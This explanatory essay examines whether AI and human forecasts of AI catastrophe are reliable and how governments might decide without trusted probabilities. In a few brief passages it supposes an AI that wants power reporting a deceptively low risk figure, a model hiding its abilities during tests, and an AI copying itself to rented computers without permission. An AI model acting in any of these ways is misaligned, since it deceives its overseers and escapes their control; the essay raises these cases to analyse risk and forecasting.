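Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to dispute claims that AI has caught up. But many of its criticisms can be checked. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes forecasters who thought AI would beat the benchmark early without necessarily being better at forecasting. Many of the benchmark's questions reward looking up data, and so many systems are tested every two weeks that one could pass by luck.

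*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and barely updated their answers, although forecasters do better in teams. It also notes that ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each platform question. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices, so it may have done little more than copy them.

A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what copying is worth. These are scores on the platform questions, where higher is better:

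| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own simple models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Anyone who always says 50% | 50 |

Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none of the entries, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did significantly better. The simple models lack the tools that competing systems can use, so their score of 51.5 probably understates what AIRO's models could do alone. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

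*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, gives another reason to doubt the parity claims, concluding that nobody has tested them rigorously enough to rule out luck or leakage. Leakage happens when a model forecasts a past event and its search results contain the answer. By November, however, Alexander could cite the Metaculus Cup as well as ForecastBench to support his view that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters. Rough parity on short-run questions seems plausible, but it is less clear how close the models could get without a crowd's forecast to start from.

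### From next month to 2100

AI catastrophe has no useful market price. The nearest substitutes are forecasts such as LEAP's, whose accuracy nobody knows. A model that forecasts well by slightly adjusting a good crowd estimate could do badly when it starts from a bad one.

Developers also can't improve their systems on this question by scoring each change against outcomes. They can learn within months whether a new search method makes a system better at predicting inflation, but they have no comparable way to tell whether it has made a forecast for 2050 better or worse. Many of the short-run questions are easy, too. In Dominus's data, half of the platform questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so a system could do well on those by recognising that the outcome was nearly settled.

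Forecasters have been especially weak at predicting AI itself. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. If AIRO's models share that bias, their figures may be too low, though forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its danger.

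Language models that match superforecasters on ordinary questions may still disagree with them about AI. AIRO's forecast of 12.3% by 2100 is far above the superforecasters' 2% in the 2022 tournament and almost the same as the experts' 12%.

### One question, 241 models

In a November 2026 study, Kauk tested far more models, 241 from 33 developers, but asked only one question about the size of the risk, the general question on existential risk from AI Impacts' survey. The models had no web access. Each gave a probability and a range it was 90% confident contained the true one, and chose the most likely cause from a list of four.

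The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. That range is far narrower than the AI researchers' 0% to 70% in 2023. In 88% of answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, and they almost never gave deliberate misuse.

More expensive models gave higher figures. Kauk estimates that a typical model would give a figure of 7% if it cost $0.03 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, and 13.2% if it cost $16. Price is a rough guide to ability, and more capable models may give higher figures because they identify more of the danger or because they have learned more of what people have written about AI risk.

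Making the models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates, but the top of their 90% range was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium setting. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, though their estimates varied less from model to model.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

The models' agreement on 10% is weaker evidence than 241 people reaching that figure independently would be, because language models learn from much of the same text, including surveys and interviews in which experts say 10%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar, and others may have been based on such sources without mentioning them.

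The survey's published median for that question was 5% until September 2026, and most of the models were released before then, so they weren't simply repeating the survey's answer. But 10% was the median for the survey's narrower question, and Hinton and others have made that figure familiar. Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of human writing, shaped by how companies train their models to respond.

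Shared errors make a large group much less useful. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, Kauk's 241 models are worth two independent forecasters, and AIRO's four are worth 1.6. Nobody can measure this correlation for AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answers.

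AIRO's models can also search the web. Unless the institute blocks the relevant pages, the models can read LEAP's forecasts, Kauk's paper and AIRO's own earlier results, so each week's forecast may partly repeat the previous one.

Kauk suggests testing whether a model's answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's text would omit every survey result and p(doom) estimate. If both copies gave 10%, the number would have to come from something else, such as the arguments about AI risk. A cheaper test would be to show a model an invented survey with a median of 30% and see how much its answer changed. A forecast that passed either test would be more independent of published numbers, but not necessarily more accurate.

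### Comparing the two projects

AIRO's 12.3% by 2100 looks close to Kauk's 10%, but the two projects asked about different things:

| | AIRO | Kauk |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome caused by AI | At least 10% of people die | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment |
| Horizon | Several, up to 2100 | None |
| Models | Four of the most capable | 241, cheap and expensive |
| Web search | Yes | No |

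As with LEAP and AI Impacts' survey, each question counts some outcomes that the other leaves out, and only Kauk's would count extinction in 2150. Either probability could therefore be higher without contradiction. The gap also doesn't establish whether searching the web leads models to give higher probabilities. Testing that would require putting both questions to the same models, with and without search.

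### Who makes the forecasters

OpenAI and Anthropic built all four of AIRO's launch models, and either company could build the system that causes a catastrophe. Both train their models how to discuss sensitive subjects, including the dangers of AI. A company might prefer reassuring answers if it is preparing to sell shares, or worrying ones if it wants a reputation for candour. The training could also shift the models' forecasts without anyone intending it.

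Two Anthropic models disagreed in the launch forecasts, with Opus 5 giving 1.5%, at least three percentage points lower than Fable 5.1. In Kauk's study, models that anyone can download gave much the same answers as closed ones. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, enough to turn 10% into about 12%. These results are some evidence against one company steering the forecasts, but all of the developers could still share a bias. Kauk's study wasn't entirely independent of the industry either, since he used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to help with the coding, analysis and writing, though he checked its output.

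A model that intended to take power would have a reason to give a low probability, and readers couldn't detect this from the number alone. Adding models from other companies would make AIRO less dependent on two developers, but the institute selects models by capability, and at launch all four models came from those two developers.

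## Should decisions rest on these probabilities?

A government that acts on a forecast of AI catastrophe has to justify its decision to people who don't believe the forecast, whether the number came from experts or from language models. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no existing forecast is good enough to justify such a decision. They restated the argument in September 2026, adding "still" to the title. They don't mind researchers making these forecasts or companies using them privately, but they object to basing public policy on them, especially policy that burdens some people much more than others, as restrictions on releasing open AI models would.

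### The case against using the numbers

One way to persuade a sceptic is to point to similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works well for car insurance, where the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%. It is harder for political events. Greece leaving the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. They think AI extinction is so unlike anything in the past that we can't use past cases to judge whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The calculations in section 5 partly support this view, since different choices of which years to count gave probabilities from 0.025% to 99% by 2100.

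Another way to estimate a probability is to use a theory of how the disaster happens. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and what governments do. Carlsmith's six steps have the form of such a model, but he set their probabilities using his own judgement.

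That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation that anybody might produce, such as an AI system cooling the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally killing everyone.

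A good record could make up for a poor explanation, but they argue that no record can show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Each would need to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

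These totals are so large partly because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If both forecasters answered the same set of questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, which is still far more than anyone has for AI catastrophe.

Their final premise is that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI. But the belief that AI is safe enough to build is also controversial, and people who reject it can't opt out of a catastrophe. Someone who sees dangerous development as an imposition on everybody else would put the burden of proof on the developers.

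Some people who give these estimates agree that the estimates have little basis. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Harford quotes with approval a similar remark Hinton made to the BBC. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging experts' answers only turns many baseless numbers into one.

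### Choosing without a number

But a decision still depends on a probability even if nobody states one. Someone who turns down fire insurance at £200 a year for a £100,000 house, and who cares only about her average costs, is acting as though the yearly chance of losing the house is below 0.2%. A government that turns down a measure against AI catastrophe is in a similar position. We can't always infer the probability from the refusal, though, because the homeowner may doubt that the insurer would pay, and the government may doubt that the measure would work.

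Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely, which is itself a judgement about risk. Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the pair say they are describing what they see as the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. But a government can learn little about a tail risk from a median outcome, because even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 20%, the median outcome would be no catastrophe.

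Words such as "unlikely" can also hide disagreement. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior people involved, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

People also misread numbers. Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. However, the size of their disagreement with Khan was easy to see only because she had given a number.

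Publishing probabilities also makes forecasters accountable. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, points out that it lets people track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to publish probabilities for AI progress, but a weaker one for catastrophe, because people who predict AI progress accurately may not predict catastrophe accurately (section 8).

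A forecast can be accurate and still leave out what a decision depends on. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think enough about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. They would not have known what to build even if their forecast had been perfect. He wonders whether swapping p(doom) estimates helps people start serious conversations about AI or avoid them.

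In other cases, a rough forecast is enough. If a bridge can carry 10 tonnes, an engineer who thinks a lorry weighs between 20 and 40 tonnes knows to keep it off. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) similarly thinks researchers can analyse a risk that has no historical frequency, provided they state their assumptions and explain which observations would change the forecast.

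### When is a number worth the effort?

Researchers who study existential risk had a related argument in 2020. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, of existential hazards, reviewed more than 60 published claims about dangers from asteroids to AI. Every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on somebody's subjective opinion. They rated the methods on a four-point scale from very low to high, and these are some of the results:

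| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| Simple extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | Low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Average of an expert survey | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
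| Network of linked probabilities | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Detailed scientific model, adapted | High | High | High | Very low |

Even a clear method can give very different answers. Two analyses of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic used the same simple model but reached probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Beard and colleagues still think people need numbers to decide which dangers to tackle first and to weigh one risk against another. They recommend more use of structured methods such as Delphi. These methods don't solve every problem, since the results of the 2026 Delphi study of AI risks in section 3 may have depended on how it divided the possible levels of harm.

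Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to them later that year in a paper that GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises. He noticed that the methods with good results were generally the hardest to use, as the table shows. He also argued that a probability matters only if it affects a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers are often less interested in the final number than in what they can learn from the analysis behind it.

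Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigour trades off against ease of use, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. They also stressed that the right kind of claim depends on the context.

Baum's point is hard to dispute, but few measures have no downside, because the money could always pay for something else. Choosing between two dangers may not require exact probabilities, though. If the same money would cut either risk by the same proportion, and the two disasters would do equal harm, a government needs to know only which is more likely. Axios reports that Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, calls any p(doom) a wild guess but also says AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If he is right, that comparison could guide spending without a percentage for either risk.

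### A break-even calculation

When a measure is costly, we can ask how high the probability must be for it to be worthwhile. Let C be its cost, r the fraction of the risk it removes, N the number of deaths in a catastrophe and V the value placed on preventing one death. The break-even probability is

p = C / (r × N × V).

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 820 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and preventing each death is worth $1 million. Preventing a catastrophe that was certain to happen would then be worth $820 trillion. If the probability of catastrophe is p, a measure that removes 1% of the risk, so that a 10% chance becomes 9.9%, would be worth $8.2 trillion multiplied by p.

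Three people might put the chance of catastrophe during the period the measure covers at 0.4%, 2% and 12%. The last two figures are the superforecasters' and experts' medians for 2100 in the 2022 tournament.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.4%? | Worth it at 2%? | Worth it at 12%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.12% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $100 billion | 1.2% | No | Yes | Yes |
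| $1 trillion | 12.2% | No | No | Just short |

All three should support the measure if it costs $10 billion, so they don't need to settle whether the risk is 0.4% or 12%. At $100 billion the sceptic should no longer support it, and at $1 trillion even the most worried of the three should be almost indifferent.

The other inputs matter as much as the probability. Using the $10 million per life from section 6 would lower every break-even figure tenfold. If the measure removed only 0.1% of the risk, every figure would rise tenfold, and any estimate of that percentage is another forecast that nobody can check.

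Narayanan and Kapoor worry that accepting that the risk is even 1% would commit governments to drastic steps such as stopping AI development. In this example, whether a 1% risk justifies such steps depends on how much of it they would remove. Removing a hundredth of the risk is worth $82 billion, while removing half is worth $4.1 trillion.

The example also leaves out any harm the measure itself does. If a $10 billion rule caused 100,000 deaths by delaying a medical advance, its full cost would be $110 billion, and the break-even probability would rise from 0.12% to 1.3%. The rule might even increase the danger, for instance by moving development to less careful companies. If a $10 billion rule had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1%, the average cut would be only 0.2%, and the break-even probability would be 0.6%. If the two outcomes were equally likely,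 the rule would not be justified at any probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to backfire, so this may be a deeper disagreement with them than the size of p(doom).

Counting future generations has the opposite effect. Suppose one in ten AI catastrophes caused extinction, and each extinction prevented 100 billion future lives, valued the same as present ones. The average loss would rise to about 11.6 billion lives, and the $1 trillion measure would break even at about 0.9% instead of 12%. If the calculation includes enough future people, almost any measure seems worthwhile, however small the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. *Democratising Risk* objects more generally that expected-value methods are hard to justify under this much uncertainty,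 and that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's values.

The calculation also counts nothing for an AI takeover in which everyone survives, or for a disaster that kills fewer people.

Finally, a decision about a protective measure must use the probability of disaster without that measure. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. The chance that the asteroid hits might be close to zero because people would divert it, but that would be a bad reason not to divert it. Some LEAP experts gave low forecasts of AI catastrophe partly because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules. A government that used those forecasts to reject such rules would make the same mistake.

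### Using a range

A government can use a range instead of a single probability, do the calculation at both ends, and follow the answer if it is the same at both. This settles the decision on the $10 billion measure above, but not the $100 billion one. The government also needs a basis for choosing the range. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers differed by a factor of more than a million, and a range that wide would settle very few decisions.

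A full distribution also shows how plausible each value is. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives about 1.6% as his best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. He prefers to show the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

That is true if the aim is to describe a typical case, but a decision-maker may still need the arithmetic mean. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the geometric mean is 1%, and at that risk the $100 billion measure would not be worth its cost. But the measure is worth $8.2 billion if the risk is 0.1% and $820 billion if it is 10%. The average is about $414 billion, most of which comes from the 10% case.

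### Waiting for a trigger

Governments and companies can also decide in advance what to do if something specific happens. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe "if-then commitments", in which an AI company promises particular safety measures if its models reach a dangerous level of ability. Nobody has to predict when the models will reach that level. The trigger could also be an incident, such as an AI system copying itself to rented computers without permission.

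Choosing a trigger still involves a judgement about probability. A company that promises to stop training when a model can help make a biological weapon must think the danger at that point is high enough to justify stopping. People may also disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies set different thresholds, that outsiders can't reliably confirm when one has been crossed, and that competition makes companies reluctant to stop. Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

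A trigger can be worded so that an alarming event doesn't set it off. The 2026 break-ins, for example, probably don't meet the criteria for the power-seeking question in section 8. A more serious problem is that triggers work only if a warning comes early enough. A model that hid its abilities during tests, or improved very suddenly, might give no warning.

### Measures that suit every estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their later essay, summarises their approach as reducing uncertainty, making society more resilient and avoiding drastic interventions.

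Mengesha and colleagues tried to find measures of this kind. They collected 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and asked which government capabilities would help in each. They deliberately gave the scenarios no probabilities. They ranked the capabilities under several rules, such as counting only those that help without backfiring, or only those that nothing else could replace.

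Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules, which suggests a government could start with these before deciding how likely each threat is. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use in 32%. These results are very preliminary, because the researchers did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities.

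The method can be biased even without probabilities, as the researchers admit. If most of the scenarios involve one threat, measures against that threat will look broadly useful. An American planning exercise had this problem, since 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism. Partial preparation may also achieve little, because in some loss-of-control scenarios the government needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.

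A larger difficulty is that the test rejects measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. The $100 billion measure is a good buy at 2%, but it fails the test because it would waste money if the risk were negligible. Englander agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that policies should make sense if the risk is low, but asked whether they shouldn't also make sense if it is high. A government that funds only cheap preparations meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much those preparations would reduce the risk.
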